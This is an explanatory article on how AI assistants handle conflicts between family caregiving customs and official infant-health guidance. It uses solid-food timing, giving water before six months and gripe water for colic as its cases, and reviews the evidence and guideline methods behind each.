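# How AI assistants should answer when caregiving customs and medical guidance conflict

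## How customs, national advice and international guidelines come apart

Parents of babies take advice from relatives, clinicians, published health guidance and now AI assistants (general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and health chatbots that companies build on the same models). These sources often disagree about feeding, minor illness and sleep. A family may follow a custom, a way of caring for a baby that is passed down through generations or common in the community. The country's official health body (such as the NHS in the UK), associations of clinicians and the World Health Organization (WHO) each publish their own guidelines. An assistant that answers a parent's question has to handle these differences in some way, even if it only repeats one source and leaves out the rest.

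Suppose a mother in Spain asks whether her four-and-a-half-month-old son can start solid food. His grandmother gave her own children cereal at three months and thinks he is late. Spanish advice is to start between four and six months, so he may begin now but need not. WHO recommends starting at six months, or 180 days, which would mean waiting about six more weeks. National advice in the UK and Sweden matches WHO's. Belgium gives the same range as Spain, according to the 2021 review *Nurturing the Early Life Gut Microbiome and Immune Maturation*.

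An assistant has to work out where the family lives, and the language of the question is a poor clue. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, point out that a question in Spanish may come from Madrid, rural Oaxaca or Buenos Aires. They also asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the US whether a language model should give the same medical answer in every language or adapt it. Anthropologists favoured adapting it, while medical professionals and language-technology researchers were split. The assistant also needs to know about the baby, such as whether he was born early, and which food the grandmother wants to give him, since a four-month-old who can manage smooth purée from a spoon usually can't manage finger food. Finally, it has to judge whether the three answers differ because somebody has the facts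 wrong or because people have weighed the same facts differently. This judgement is the hardest, and it depends on how health bodies make guidelines.

### From studies to a recommendation

WHO, England's guideline body NICE and many others use a method called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which *Ideometrics* (2025) describes as the dominant approach. GRADE separately rates how certain the evidence is and how strongly the panel recommends acting on it, two ratings that readers tend to merge.

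The work starts with a narrow question. WHO's panel on feeding children from 6 to 23 months asked, for example, whether babies of 6 to 11 months who don't get breast milk do better on infant formula or on animal milk. Reviewers then look for every study that compares the two and, where they can, pool the results. They rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. They lower the rating if the studies are open to bias, if results conflict or are imprecise, if the children studied differ from the children the advice is for, or if unwelcome results may have gone unpublished. A low rating means that better studies could well change the estimate, not that the effect is small.

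The panel must still decide what to recommend, and for this it uses an evidence-to-decision framework, a fixed list of considerations that its members discuss one by one. When the advice is for an individual patient, *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) puts three considerations first: the balance of benefits, harms and burdens; the certainty of the evidence; and what patients value. Cost, feasibility, acceptability and equity come second, and they matter most when the advice is for a whole population. The panel then makes its recommendation either strong or conditional (the older word is "weak"). According to an earlier GRADE paper, *Going from evidence to recommendations*, most informed patients would choose what a strong recommendation advises, but their choices would vary with their values when the recommendation is conditional.

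Panels don't always assign strengths to recommendations as the method suggests, which is a problem for an assistant that speaks firmly about strong recommendations and offers conditional ones as a choice. Except in special circumstances, Guyatt reserves strong recommendations for evidence of high or moderate certainty. WHO's recommendation to start solids at six months is strong but rests on low-certainty evidence. Its recommendation to continue breastfeeding up to two years or beyond is also strong, but rests on evidence of very low certainty.

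Eleven paediatric and allergy societies disputed this in a joint reply to WHO, *World Health Organization (WHO) guideline on the complementary feeding of infants* (Fewtrell and colleagues, 2024). They note that WHO's own review linked breastfeeding in the second year to higher odds of underweight (1.25 times) and wasting (2.16 times). WHO's panel argued that mothers may breastfeed for longer because a child is growing poorly. It based its recommendation largely on other grounds, including the nutrients and immune components of breast milk and the money that families save. The societies would leave the decision to mother and child. They also complain that the framework "gives the appearance of subjectivity", because in most cases the panel had no data on the extra considerations.

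WHO's panel acknowledged that it often relied on its members' experience when studies of values, costs or acceptability were missing. The societies' complaint about this is reasonable but not decisive, because a panel without studies can only use its judgement or say nothing, and the societies' alternative is also a judgement. Their more practical worry is that people will quote the recommendations without their strength or certainty. An assistant that tells a parent only that "WHO strongly recommends six months" leaves out the certainty, as well as WHO's remark that this is a public health recommendation and that some infants may benefit from starting earlier. That remark is relevant to the mother in Spain because she is asking about one baby.

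### Why the same studies lead to different advice

The question about formula and animal milk shows how this happens. WHO's reviewers pooled two randomised trials (which assign people to treatments by chance) and found that babies on cow's milk had about four times the risk of anaemia of babies on formula, with a plausible range of 1.7 to 9.7 times. The evidence was of low certainty. WHO's panel concluded that either milk was acceptable because formula costs much more, families can supply iron in other ways, and the babies grew equally well.

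Fewtrell and colleagues looked at the same reviews and recommended formula for families who can get it, afford it and prepare it safely, and full-fat animal milk for those who can't. The societies and WHO differ partly over which harms to count. The societies worry about excess protein from cow's milk and later obesity, and they cite cohort studies from the UK and Iceland that were left out by WHO's reviewers, who considered only studies comparing the two milks directly. But much of the difference comes from who the advice is for. WHO wrote one recommendation for rich and poor countries alike, so a low price counts for a lot. The societies' advice looks better for a family in Madrid with safe tap water and a supermarket nearby, though they and WHO hardly disagree about a family that would have to dilute expensive formula with unsafe water.

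It is hard to tell how much of a dispute like this comes from the evidence and how much from judgement, because the two sides rarely use the same evidence. A case from rheumatology allows a closer comparison because both panels used much of the same evidence. Darzi, Harfouche and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptation of the 2015 American College of Rheumatology treatment guideline*, describe how a panel for the Eastern Mediterranean took the American evidence reviews on rheumatoid arthritis, added five newly published trials and reconsidered eight recommendations. The panel changed five of the eight from strong to conditional, citing cost for all five, equity for four, and the balance of benefits and harms and acceptability for one each. Certainty ratings fell for three of the eight recommendations, but most of the reasons the panel gave for softening its advice were about local conditions.

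Castenmiller, de Henauw and colleagues (2019) assessed 283 studies for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) in *Appropriate age range for introduction of complementary feeding into an infant's diet*. They found no convincing evidence that solids before six months either harm or help, except in babies at risk of running low on iron, who may benefit. This assumed food of a suitable texture, adequate nutrition and good hygiene. They could not set a single age for European babies, and noted that even if a baby is able to start earlier, doing so isn't necessarily needed or desirable. They left public health recommendations to national authorities because these are outside EFSA's remit. A government could accept all of these findings and still advise parents to start at six months, perhaps because one age is easier to remember than a range, or because it expects some parents to start early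 whatever it advises.

Parents may therefore need to know the reasons for a recommendation to tell whether it is relevant to their own situation. *Users' experiences with an interactive Evidence to Decision (iEtD) framework* (2021) makes this point about health decisions in general. In its *Infant Feeding Guidance Summary*, the European Society for Paediatric Gastroenterology, Hepatology and Nutrition (ESPGHAN), one of the eleven societies, recommends starting solids between 17 and 26 weeks, but limits this advice mainly to Europe and similar places with safe water and reliable health care.

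### Four kinds of conflict

Disagreements between families and health bodies come in four kinds, and they call for different replies:

- The custom is harmful and the authorities agree. Routine drinks of water for a newborn are an example. Too much water can lower the sodium in a baby's blood far enough to cause seizures.
- The custom has little benefit, and its risk depends on the product. Gripe water, a remedy that shops sell for colic, has no single recipe, so the answer depends on what is in the bottle.
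- The authorities themselves differ on what to recommend, as they do on the age for first solid foods.
- The authorities agree on the risk but differ on what to tell parents. With bed-sharing, there is broad agreement on the circumstances that make it most dangerous. Some bodies tell all parents not to do it, while others also explain how to make it safer for parents who will do it anyway.

An assistant that is as strict about when to start first foods as it is about giving water to newborns will tell the mother in Spain that she is wrong to start now, even though her own country's advice allows it. The opposite error, presenting water for a newborn as one tradition among several, is worse because the water can harm the baby.

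The same custom can also move from one kind to another as the baby's age changes. Authorities differ on cereal at four and a half months, but neither Spain, WHO nor ESPGHAN would support giving it at three months, as the grandmother did. Their agreement is firmer than the evidence, though. Castenmiller and colleagues found no convincing sign of harm at any age in the studies they included, some of which covered babies under four months. An assistant can tell the grandmother's family that no health body recommends starting that early, but telling them that she put her children in danger would be an overstatement.

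Some customs are earlier medical advice that families kept following after the official advice changed. The UK did not adopt WHO's recommendation to start solid food at six months until 2003, so a British grandmother who suggests starting earlier may be repeating what a clinic told her.

### Where parents get their advice

Helps, Mancz and Dean (2025), in *Adherence to Guidance About Complementary Feeding and Vitamin D Supplementation in Infants*, asked parents in Portsmouth, England, what they had relied on when they started solids. The 205 questionnaires they analysed were collected between 2016 and 2018, before chatbots were in common use. Three quarters of the parents had used the internet, 55% a health visitor (a nurse who supports families with young children), 49% friends with babies of the same age and 30% their own mother. Those who had consulted their mother were 72% less likely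 to wait until 24 weeks, the cut-off the researchers used for following the guideline. Those who had asked a family doctor or similar professional were 64% less likely to wait. Only 25 parents had done so, and some may have gone because their baby had a particular problem, but the result suggests that relatives may not be the only source of advice that departs from the guideline. On average the babies started solids at 22.6 weeks, which is early by British standards but within the range that Spain and Belgium recommend.

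Figures on AI are more recent but less specific to babies. *AI and Parenting* (2026), from the Chicago hospital Lurie Children's, reports an April 2026 survey of 1,004 US parents of children up to 17. Of these parents, 81% had used AI for parenting tasks, and health or medical information was the most common use, at 53%. At some point, 31% had followed AI advice over their own instincts, and 30% of that group (roughly one in eleven of all parents surveyed) had done so on a health matter. Half said they always double-check what AI tells them about parenting, and 9% said they never do. It is unknown how many of these parents were asking about a baby.

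Two in five parents of young children said in a poll that they find it hard to tell good advice from bad on social media, according to Michigan Medicine's *Parents of young kids increasingly turn to social media for parenting advice*.

Mothers of babies in one Australian health district were more reserved about AI. *Exploring Women's Perspectives on Receiving AI-Enabled Digital Support for Infant Feeding* (Stanley, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 164 women between August 2023 and July 2024. Of these, 53% were open to AI telling them when to see a professional about breastfeeding, and 41% were open to AI advice on breastfeeding problems. The paper counted "somewhat open" as not open, so a looser definition would give higher percentages. Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander women had 71% lower odds of being open to AI suggesting they see a professional.

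Some parents now come across an AI assistant without looking for one. For example, the baby-tracking app Huckleberry has added an AI chat feature. The company says in Childmags' *Would you let AI help raise your kids* that the feature can draw on the child's age and recent sleep and feeding logs. A general chatbot has to ask for the baby's age or assume one.

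## Water before six months

In Niger, about 56% of babies drink plain water before six months, and only 23% of those under six months are fed breast milk alone, according to UNICEF's *No Water, Breastfeed Only*. Across West and Central Africa, around 40% of babies under six months were getting water as well as breast milk in 2017, according to Michaud-Létourneau, Gayard and colleagues (2023) in *"Stronger with Breastmilk Only" Initiative in 5 African Countries*. The practice is common in South Asia too. The RICE Institute, a research group that works in India, cites a survey of 100 Indian districts in which more than a fifth of babies drank water in their first month. In Pakistan, the share of babies under six months who had only breast milk and plain water rose from 11.0% in 1990–91 to 17.1% in 2006–07, according to *Trends in breastfeeding and complementary feeding practices in Pakistan,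 1990-2007*.

Families often worry about heat and thirst. In group discussions for *Breastfeeding practices and social norms in Kinshasa, Democratic Republic of the Congo*, 37 of 54 mothers said they had given water before six months. One had meant to wait, but when her baby was five months old, his father and paternal aunts asked her to give him water because the weather was warm. In *Cultural beliefs, attitudes and perceptions of lactating mothers on exclusive breastfeeding*, women in urban Gambia said that babies cannot survive without water. One mother who gave only breast milk said her relatives thought she was neglecting her child.

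Families also give young babies water for reasons other than heat. Some families in Burkina Faso offer a newborn water as they would offer it to a guest, according to Alive & Thrive, a programme that promotes breastfeeding. Elsewhere, relatives give newborns drinks to clear the first dark stools from the gut. *A systematic review of hot weather impacts on infant feeding practices* (Edney, Kovats and colleagues, 2022) describes a custom in a Pakistani slum in which an important family member gave the first feed to pass on moral values. The review also includes a study from Lesotho, where mothers often said nurses had told them to give water.

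Many mothers who give water would say that they breastfeed exclusively. Shittu, King and colleagues (2026), in *I just felt there was not going to be issues*, analysed interviews with 36 women in Jigawa, northern Nigeria. Most could recite the official definition, which excludes water, but still counted breast milk plus water as exclusive breastfeeding because they gave no formula or food. One gave water at night so that her babies would not get used to night feeds. An assistant that asks "Is he exclusively breastfed?" may therefore get a misleading yes. It would do better to ask what the baby has had to drink since yesterday, including water.

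### How water can harm a young baby

Water fills a baby's small stomach without providing nourishment, so the baby takes less milk at the next feed. The breast makes less milk when the baby empties it less often. The mother may then think she doesn't have enough milk and give more water or food. Breast milk has roughly 65 kcal per 100 ml. A two-month-old who needs about 500 kcal a day and drinks 100 ml of water in place of milk loses about an eighth of the day's energy.

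The water may also carry germs that cause diarrhoea. Mothers may already know this. Edney and colleagues report, as one explanation for a seasonal pattern in Egypt, that women held back extra drinks when diarrhoea was common because they feared contaminated water. Boiling kills the germs, but the water still takes the place of breast milk.

The other danger is that water, even clean water, can dilute the sodium in a baby's blood. Plain water contains almost no sodium, and the kidneys have to remove surplus water as dilute urine. A young baby's kidneys filter blood slowly, so water can build up faster than they remove it and cause hyponatraemia, a blood sodium below about 135 mmol/L. Water then moves from the diluted blood into the body's cells, which swell. When brain cells swell, the baby may become drowsy, vomit or have a seizure.

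By a rough calculation, retaining 350 ml of plain water would lower a 5 kg baby's sodium level from a normal 140 mmol/L to about 127 mmol/L. The baby starts with about 3.5 litres of body water, which at 140 mmol/L gives 490 mmol of sodium. The extra water spreads the same 490 mmol through 3.85 litres. The table repeats the calculation for smaller amounts and for a 3 kg newborn with about 2.25 litres of body water.

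| Plain water retained | Sodium in a 5 kg baby | Sodium in a 3 kg newborn |
|---|---|---|
| 30 ml | 139 mmol/L | 138 mmol/L |
| 60 ml | 138 mmol/L | 136 mmol/L |
| 150 ml | 134 mmol/L | 131 mmol/L |
| 350 ml | 127 mmol/L | 121 mmol/L |

These amounts are for water retained. A healthy baby passes much of the water as urine, especially if the drinks are spread over a day, so the sum overstates the effect of most drinks. It also leaves out the sodium in milk. But a baby with diarrhoea loses sodium, and illness can trigger a hormone that makes the kidneys retain water, so the real fall can be larger than the sum suggests. A fast drop is also more dangerous, because the brain can partly adapt to a drop over several days but not to one over a few hours. A parent can't use the sum to judge whether a particular baby is safe, but it does show why a few sips and several bottles call for different replies.

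Excess water can cause seizures in babies. Houck, Ganti and Vera (2019), in *A Case of Hyponatremia-induced Seizures in an Infant Secondary to Water Intoxication*, state that hyponatraemia is the leading cause of new seizures without fever in babies under six months whose examination is otherwise normal, most commonly because of inappropriate feeding. Their patient, in Florida, had been given almond milk. *Infantile Status Epilepticus* describes a five-month-old girl whose family gave her too much water between frequent formula feeds. She had seizures and a puffy face, and her brain scan was normal, as it is in most such cases. Reports like these show the mechanism and the warning signs, but not how many babies drink water without harm. Most babies in Niger drink water, so severe hyponatraemia must be rare relative to the practice, and reduced milk intake and infection probably do more harm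 overall.

Over-diluted formula has the same effect and is easier to miss, because the parent sees a normal bottle of milk. *Infantile Status Epilepticus* lists it among the causes of water intoxication. Parents may stretch the powder to save money, or add water in hot weather because they think the baby is thirsty. A 5 kg baby drinks about 750 ml of formula a day. At half strength, the baby gets the equivalent of 375 ml of proper formula and 375 ml of extra water. That is slightly more water than in the worked example, and a hungry baby may want more. An assistant that asks only whether the baby drinks water will not learn that the formula is diluted.

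### Do breastfed babies need water in the heat?

The relatives' worry is reasonable, since babies do lose water by sweating and breathing. Edney and colleagues found nine studies of hydration in breastfed babies, most of them done in hot places. In all nine, babies who had only breast milk stayed normally hydrated.

Almroth and Bidinger (1990) worked in four Indian villages in the hottest and driest season, at 35 to 40 °C. They collected 63 urine samples from 31 babies under six months who were fed only breast milk. When the body is short of water, the kidneys save it and the urine becomes more concentrated. The average sample was fairly dilute, at 322 mosmol per litre (a count of dissolved particles), but the highest was 1,234, which is about as concentrated as an adult's urine gets. The average is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that every baby had water to spare. The study had no comparison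 group, and Edney and colleagues rate its quality as poor.

A study by Sachdev and colleagues (1991), which reviewers rate as good, compared babies on breast milk alone with babies who also had water, among 45 healthy boys aged one to four months in a tropical climate. The two groups did not differ significantly in urine output, the concentration of urine or blood, weight change or body temperature. After adjustment for other differences, the boys on breast milk alone drank more milk and more fluid in total, which casts some doubt on the idea that giving a baby water increases his overall fluid intake. However, the mothers were not truly randomised, so some of the difference may have come from the families.

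A smaller study in Pakistan came closest to testing what happens when a family stops giving water. Ashraf and colleagues had the mothers of 26 babies withhold water for eight days. The babies gained weight, and their blood showed no sign of dehydration. The researchers later gave them desmopressin, a drug that makes the kidneys retain water, and their urine became more concentrated, which showed that their kidneys had not been working at their limit. Low-birthweight babies born at term don't seem to need extra water either. In *Exclusively breastfed, low birthweight term infants do not need supplemental water* (2000), researchers in Honduras tested the urine of low-birthweight boys at two and eight weeks old, at 22 to 36 °C, and found it dilute in all of them.

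I would not stretch these results to every baby.

The highest temperature any of the nine teams recorded was 41 °C, but the RICE Institute's post about babies in summer cites a forecast of 45 °C for Sitapur in north India. None of the teams measured whether the mothers were short of water. Nearly all the babies were healthy and feeding well, and none of the studies set out to test babies fed only on formula.

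A breastfed baby who is not feeding well can become dangerously dehydrated. *Fatal Hypernatremic Dehydration in a Term Exclusively Breastfed Newborn* is about the opposite sodium problem, a blood level above 145 mmol/L, which mostly affects babies who get too little milk in the first days or weeks. High sodium can cause brain damage and death. Such a baby needs urgent medical care and more milk, so "breast milk has all the water he needs" is a harmful answer to a parent who says the baby barely sucks.

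### What the official guidance says

Health authorities agree that breastfed babies generally don't need water before about six months. WHO's *Infant and young child feeding* advises against any additional food or drink, "even water, unless medically necessary". The CDC and the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) also recommend breast milk alone for about six months. The NHS tells parents that a fully breastfed baby needs no water before starting solids. Burkina Faso, which is much hotter than Britain, gives the same advice, and its health minister recorded the voice-over for a video explaining why newborns should not have water.

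The agreement does not extend to formula-fed babies in hot weather. The NHS allows them a little cooled boiled water on top of their usual feeds, while US advice is breast milk or formula only until about six months, with no general exception for heat. WHO's sentence comes from a list of ways to support breastfeeding, and the Burkina Faso campaign was also about breastfeeding, so neither resolves this difference. The British position has a physiological basis, because formula leaves the kidneys more waste to excrete than breast milk does. The American position is also defensible, because a simple rule leaves less room for a parent to replace feeds with water or dilute the formula. The hot-climate studies don't establish which advice is better. By the table above, 30 ml of extra water would barely change a 5 kg baby's sodium level, so an assistant has no grounds for telling a British parent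 who follows NHS advice that she is endangering her baby.

Sips of water are normal once a baby starts solids. The NHS suggests offering them from a cup with meals, and the CDC allows about 120 to 240 ml a day from six months. Because the NHS guidance depends on starting solids and the CDC's on age, they differ for a baby who starts solids at four and a half months, like the boy in Spain.

"Medically necessary" chiefly means oral rehydration solution, a measured mixture of salts and sugar that clinicians recommend for babies with diarrhoea. WHO's standard solution has 75 mmol of sodium per litre. If the 5 kg baby in the worked example retained 350 ml of it instead of plain water, his sodium would fall to about 134 mmol/L rather than 127. The solution also replaces salt that a baby loses through diarrhoea. A parent who hears "no water before six months" and stops giving the solution could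 seriously harm the baby.

### Campaigns against early water

The largest recent campaign is "Stronger With Breastmilk Only", which UNICEF, WHO and Alive & Thrive launched in West and Central Africa in 2019. Governments adapt its materials, train health workers and broadcast the message that babies need no water in their first six months. Michaud-Létourneau and colleagues, some of whom work for UNICEF or Alive & Thrive, evaluated it in five countries using about 300 documents and 43 interviews. They found progress on laws, funding, training and coordination. In Chad, for example, two phone companies agreed to send free messages to nearly five million subscribers. They did not measure whether fewer babies drank water. The Communication Initiative's summary of the four-country part of this work, *"Stronger With Breastmilk Only" Initiative*, warns against assuming that a policy will be implemented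 just because it exists.

National trends don't supply the missing evidence. Exclusive breastfeeding in Burkina Faso rose from 38.2% in 2012 to 64.3% in 2020, according to *Countries' experiences scaling up national breastfeeding, protection, promotion and support programmes*, but the campaign launched nationally there only in June 2020. UNICEF's *The Breastfeeding Journey of Liberian Mothers* reports that the rate in Liberia, in the same region, fell from 55.2% in 2019–2020 to 41.1% in 2025.

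The evidence is better for an earlier Alive & Thrive programme in rural Burkina Faso. *The effect of the Alive & Thrive initiative on exclusive breastfeeding* (Cresswell, Ganaba and colleagues, 2019) reports a cluster trial that randomly assigned whole communes (groups of villages) to the programme or to ordinary services. The programme trained health workers and village volunteers, and held monthly meetings for husbands, mothers-in-law and grandmothers as well as mothers. After two years, 92.5% of mothers in the programme's communes reported exclusive breastfeeding, compared with 53.6% in the others, and 33.8% agreed that a baby needs water as well as breast milk, compared with 69.2%. A similar programme in Bangladesh raised reported exclusive breastfeeding by 36.2 percentage points, according to *Changing maternal, infant and young child nutrition practices*.

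The real effect is probably smaller, because mothers who have heard a message many times know which answer the interviewer hopes for. Researchers can check mothers' reports by giving the mother a harmless dose of heavy water and measuring how much of it reaches the baby, which shows how much other fluid the baby drinks. *Social Desirability Bias in a Randomized Controlled Trial That Included Breastfeeding Promotion* collects several such checks. In Cameroon, exclusive breastfeeding was 45% by mothers' reports and 11% by the test. In India, at three months, the figures were 90% and 23%. In Bangladesh the two methods nearly agreed, at 78% and 82%. A check in the Burkina Faso trial area found that mothers over-reported in both groups, and more so where the programme was running. Cresswell and colleagues had tried to limit the problem by asking about 29 separate foods and drinks, without ever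 asking about "exclusive breastfeeding". They also note that a grandmother may give water without the mother knowing.

Even so, politeness alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 39 points. The study did not test whether the babies were healthier. The programme reached the relatives who often decide whether a baby gets water, whereas an assistant usually hears from one parent, who then has to relay the answer to the rest of the family.

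### A reply to a parent

Suppose a parent writes that her mother-in-law has been giving her two-month-old son water during a heatwave, and asks whether this is all right. The parent hasn't said how much he drank, how he is now or what milk he has. A reply could run:

> How much water has he had today, and when did he last have some? Is he having breast milk, formula or both, and has anyone added extra water to his formula? How is he now? He needs emergency help straight away, before you answer me, if he has had a seizure, is limp or hard to wake, keeps vomiting, has a puffy face, feels unusually cold or won't feed. He also needs to be seen urgently if he has a temperature of 38 °C or more, or far fewer wet nappies than usual. If he is feeding and behaving normally and has only had a few sips, they are very unlikely to have hurt him. If he has had more than that, or has water every day, you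 should call a doctor or nurse today even if he seems well. For now, he should have no plain water and should be offered milk more often, including at night. Too much water can lower the salt in a young baby's blood, and it fills him up so that he drinks less milk. If he is breastfed and feeding well, your milk gives him enough water even in hot weather. If he has formula, it should be mixed exactly as the tin says. Some countries allow formula-fed babies a little cooled boiled water in the heat, so I can be more specific if you tell me where you live. If a doctor or nurse has told you to give him oral rehydration solution, you should keep giving it as they said, because it contains salts he needs and plain water can't replace it. Your mother-in-law is right to worry about the heat, and nurses in some places used to recommend water. She could help by keeping him somewhere cool and bringing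 him to you for extra feeds.

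## Gripe water for colic

Gripe water is a sweet liquid that parents give by spoon or syringe to babies who cry a lot or seem to have wind. Jain, Gunasekaran and colleagues (2015), in *Gripe Water Administration in Infants 1-6 months of Age*, surveyed 335 mothers at a clinic in Puducherry, south India, and found that 64% gave it, most of them at least once a day. Oshikoya, Senbanjo and Njokanma (2009), in *Self-medication for infants with colic in Lagos, Nigeria*, reported on 353 babies whose mothers had treated their colic at home with medicines. Of these babies, 30% had been given gripe water. It is less common in the US, but it was among the most popular herbal products for babies in a survey of about 3,000 American mothers, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

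### From a Nottingham pharmacy to a family custom

William Woodward, a pharmacist in Nottingham, England, invented gripe water in 1851. He based it on the medicine local doctors used to treat "fen fever", a form of malaria. According to Australian Pharmacist's *Gripe Water*, his product contained alcohol, dill oil, sodium bicarbonate, sugar and water. He registered the name as a trademark in 1876. Gripe water spread around the world as the wives of British diplomats and servicemen recommended it wherever they were posted. Its advertising slogan, "Granny told Mother, and Mother told me", presented a shop product as a family custom well before it became one in India or Nigeria.

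The origin of gripe water is now easy to miss. *Exclusive breastfeeding in first-time mothers in rural Kenya* describes it as a mixture from Ayurveda, a traditional Indian system of medicine. In Puducherry, 18% of the mothers who used gripe water said older relatives had insisted on it.

Western doctors had their own customs for colic. The medical article *Selections and Abstracts* (1901) describes the small doses of alkali in colic prescriptions as unlikely to do much and "more a traditional practice". It also quotes a favourite recipe of the physician Dewees, which contained tincture of opium.

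Woodward's original recipe was 3.6% alcohol, and some rival brands reached 9%. The British formula lost its alcohol and sugar in 1992. Gripe water began as a British product, so an assistant that describes it as an Asian or African folk remedy that Western medicine rejects is wrong about its history. The assistant may also be contradicting the family's doctor. In the Lagos survey, hospital doctors prescribed gripe water to 43% of the colicky babies for whom they prescribed a medicine.

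### Why almost anything seems to cure colic

Colic is excessive crying in a baby who is otherwise healthy. The usual definition is crying for more than three hours a day, on more than three days a week, for at least three weeks. The baby often screams in the late afternoon or evening, draws up the knees, goes red, passes wind and is hard to soothe. The cause is unknown, but proposed explanations include trapped gas, immature gut movements, food allergy, gut bacteria and tension between parent and baby. Estimates of how many babies have colic range from 4% to 28%, depending on the place and the definition.

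Colic starts in the first few weeks of life and goes away without treatment, usually between three and five months of age, so families have a very hard time telling whether a remedy works. Suppose a six-week-old girl cries for three hours a day and her parents start giving her gripe water. Three weeks later she cries for two hours a day. Her parents and the grandmother who recommended the gripe water have seen her crying fall by a third, but it might have fallen just as much without it.

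A fall of this size can happen without any active treatment. In *Infantile Colic Treated With Bifidobacterium longum CECT7894 and Pediococcus pentosaceus CECT8330*, a trial of two gut bacteria, some of the babies received a placebo, a dummy treatment with no active ingredient. Their typical crying time was 62 minutes a day after one week and 40 minutes after three, a fall of about a third in a fortnight. (The babies on the bacteria did better still, at 14 minutes.)

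Timing also makes gripe water seem more effective. Parents tend to try a remedy after a few unusually bad days, and the next few are likely to be better whatever they do. Being picked up and given something sweet may also comfort the baby immediately, and a parent would reasonably credit the gripe water.

Researchers can make the same mistake. *Efficacy of a mixture of simethicone and tyndallized bacillus coagulans* is a pilot study in which all 41 babies got the treatment. After 28 days, crying had at least halved in 89% of them. The researchers compared this with an estimated natural reduction of 39%, but without a placebo group it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the mixture.

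### Untested and tested remedies

Nobody seems to have published a trial of gripe water against a placebo. A trial in Kashan, Iran, compared a gripe water made from cumin and dill with a rival herbal syrup in 64 babies, but its results are not available and would not settle much if they were. According to its registry entry, IRCT's *Studying the effect of Herbal Drug Entitled Baby Colic Included Melissa Officinalis* (2025), the trial had no placebo group, so if both groups cried less after a week, it would be unclear whether both syrups had worked or neither had. The entry also shows that the researchers registered the trial only after recruitment had finished and that the maker of the rival syrup paid for it.

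In the Puducherry survey, Jain and colleagues found colic in 29 of the 215 babies who had gripe water and in only one of the 120 who did not. They concluded that gripe water does not prevent colic, and people who say it doesn't work or is harmful often cite the survey. But the crying may well have come first, because a mother whose baby screams every evening is more likely to buy a colic remedy. The survey collected data on colic and gripe water use at the same time, so it doesn't show which came first.

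Its findings on side effects are also weaker than they look. Constipation was more common with gripe water (19.5% against 5.8%), but here too some mothers may have given gripe water because the baby's digestion already seemed poor. The paper calls the difference in vomiting significant, but there were only 12 cases against 3, and the range for the odds ratio (0.64 to 8.3) includes 1, so the result is compatible with no difference.

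Other colic remedies have been tested in clinical trials. Cochrane's *Pain-relieving agents for infantile colic*, a 2016 review, covers 18 trials with 1,014 babies. In three trials of herbal products, treated babies cried for about 1.3 hours a day less than babies on placebo and were about twice as likely to improve. These effects are large, but they varied greatly between trials, and the trials were small and had serious flaws. The reviewers concluded that herbal products "cannot be recommended".

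Fennel, an ingredient of some gripe waters, did well in a placebo-controlled trial. In *The effect of fennel (Foeniculum Vulgare) seed oil emulsion in infantile colic*, the number needed to treat was two, with a plausible range of two to four, meaning that for every two babies given fennel oil, one improved who would not have improved on placebo. Few medicines work that well, so larger trials need to confirm the figure. The result is also weak evidence for gripe waters made with dill and bicarbonate, or with an unstated amount of fennel.

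Results for *Lactobacillus reuteri*, a gut bacterium sold as drops, are mixed. *Probiotics for infantile colic* (Anabrees, Indrio and colleagues, 2013) found three trials of such bacteria, with a total of 220 babies, all breastfed. The early trials of *L. reuteri* were encouraging, but *Treating infant colic with the probiotic Lactobacillus reuteri* notes that they were small and that parents in one of them knew which treatment their baby was getting. It reports a larger placebo-controlled trial of 167 babies, some of them formula-fed, in which the drops didn't help. After a month, the babies who had them cried or fussed for 49 minutes a day more than the others. In October 2026, *Efficacy of a Limosilactobacillus reuteri DSM 17938 and BG-R46® Formulation* reported that mostly breastfed babies cried less after a week on a mixture of two strains, but it called for larger trials. These drops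 have better support than gripe water for breastfed babies, but there is little reason to buy them for formula-fed babies.

Of these remedies, simethicone, which is meant to break up gas bubbles, comes closest to having been shown in trials not to work. In two trials with 110 babies, those given simethicone were 0.95 times as likely to improve as those given placebo, with a plausible range of 0.73 to 1.23. This makes a large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a small one.

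An assistant can say that researchers looked for a benefit from simethicone and didn't find one, but it can only say that nobody has tested gripe water properly. There are still reasons to doubt that gripe water works. Adhisivam (2012), in *Is gripe water baby-friendly?*, argues that bicarbonate has no role because excess stomach acid doesn't cause colic. An assistant can fairly say, "It probably doesn't do much, but nobody has tested it well." It shouldn't say, "Studies show it doesn't work," because a mother who looks for those studies will find a survey that can't support the claim.

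### What can be wrong with a bottle

The risks of gripe water vary with its ingredients. Two products on sale in Australia both contain sugar and dill oil. One also has caraway, cardamom, cinnamon and clove oils, and the other has coriander oil, peppermint oil and chamomile. Neither lists bicarbonate as an active ingredient.

The British version of Woodward's contains bicarbonate. Reckitt Benckiser's specification for health professionals, *Woodwards Gripe Water*, gives the dose for a baby of one to six months as one 5 ml spoonful up to six times a day. Six spoonfuls contain about 94 mg of sodium (15.7 mg each), which nearly doubles the roughly 100 mg a day that a young baby gets from breast milk. Healthy kidneys can cope with this, but in overdose the bicarbonate can raise blood sodium and make the blood too alkaline, causing drowsiness, irritability and, in severe cases, seizures. Babies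 with kidney problems should not have this gripe water.

Woodward's also contains propylene glycol, a solvent that newborns clear slowly. At the full dose, a 4 kg baby gets 300 mg of it per kilogram a day. The maker advises parents to talk to a doctor or pharmacist first, especially if the baby takes other medicines that contain propylene glycol.

Plain water is dangerous because it dilutes the blood, but that danger hardly applies to this product, which has about 137 mmol of sodium per litre, close to the level in blood. A gripe water made only from herbs and water would have very little sodium, but 30 ml a day is a small amount. If that replaced the same amount of breast milk, a two-month-old would miss only about 20 kcal, or 4% of a day's energy. That loss is a poor reason to alarm a parent who gives a spoonful or two, though it matters more for a newborn who is just learning to feed.

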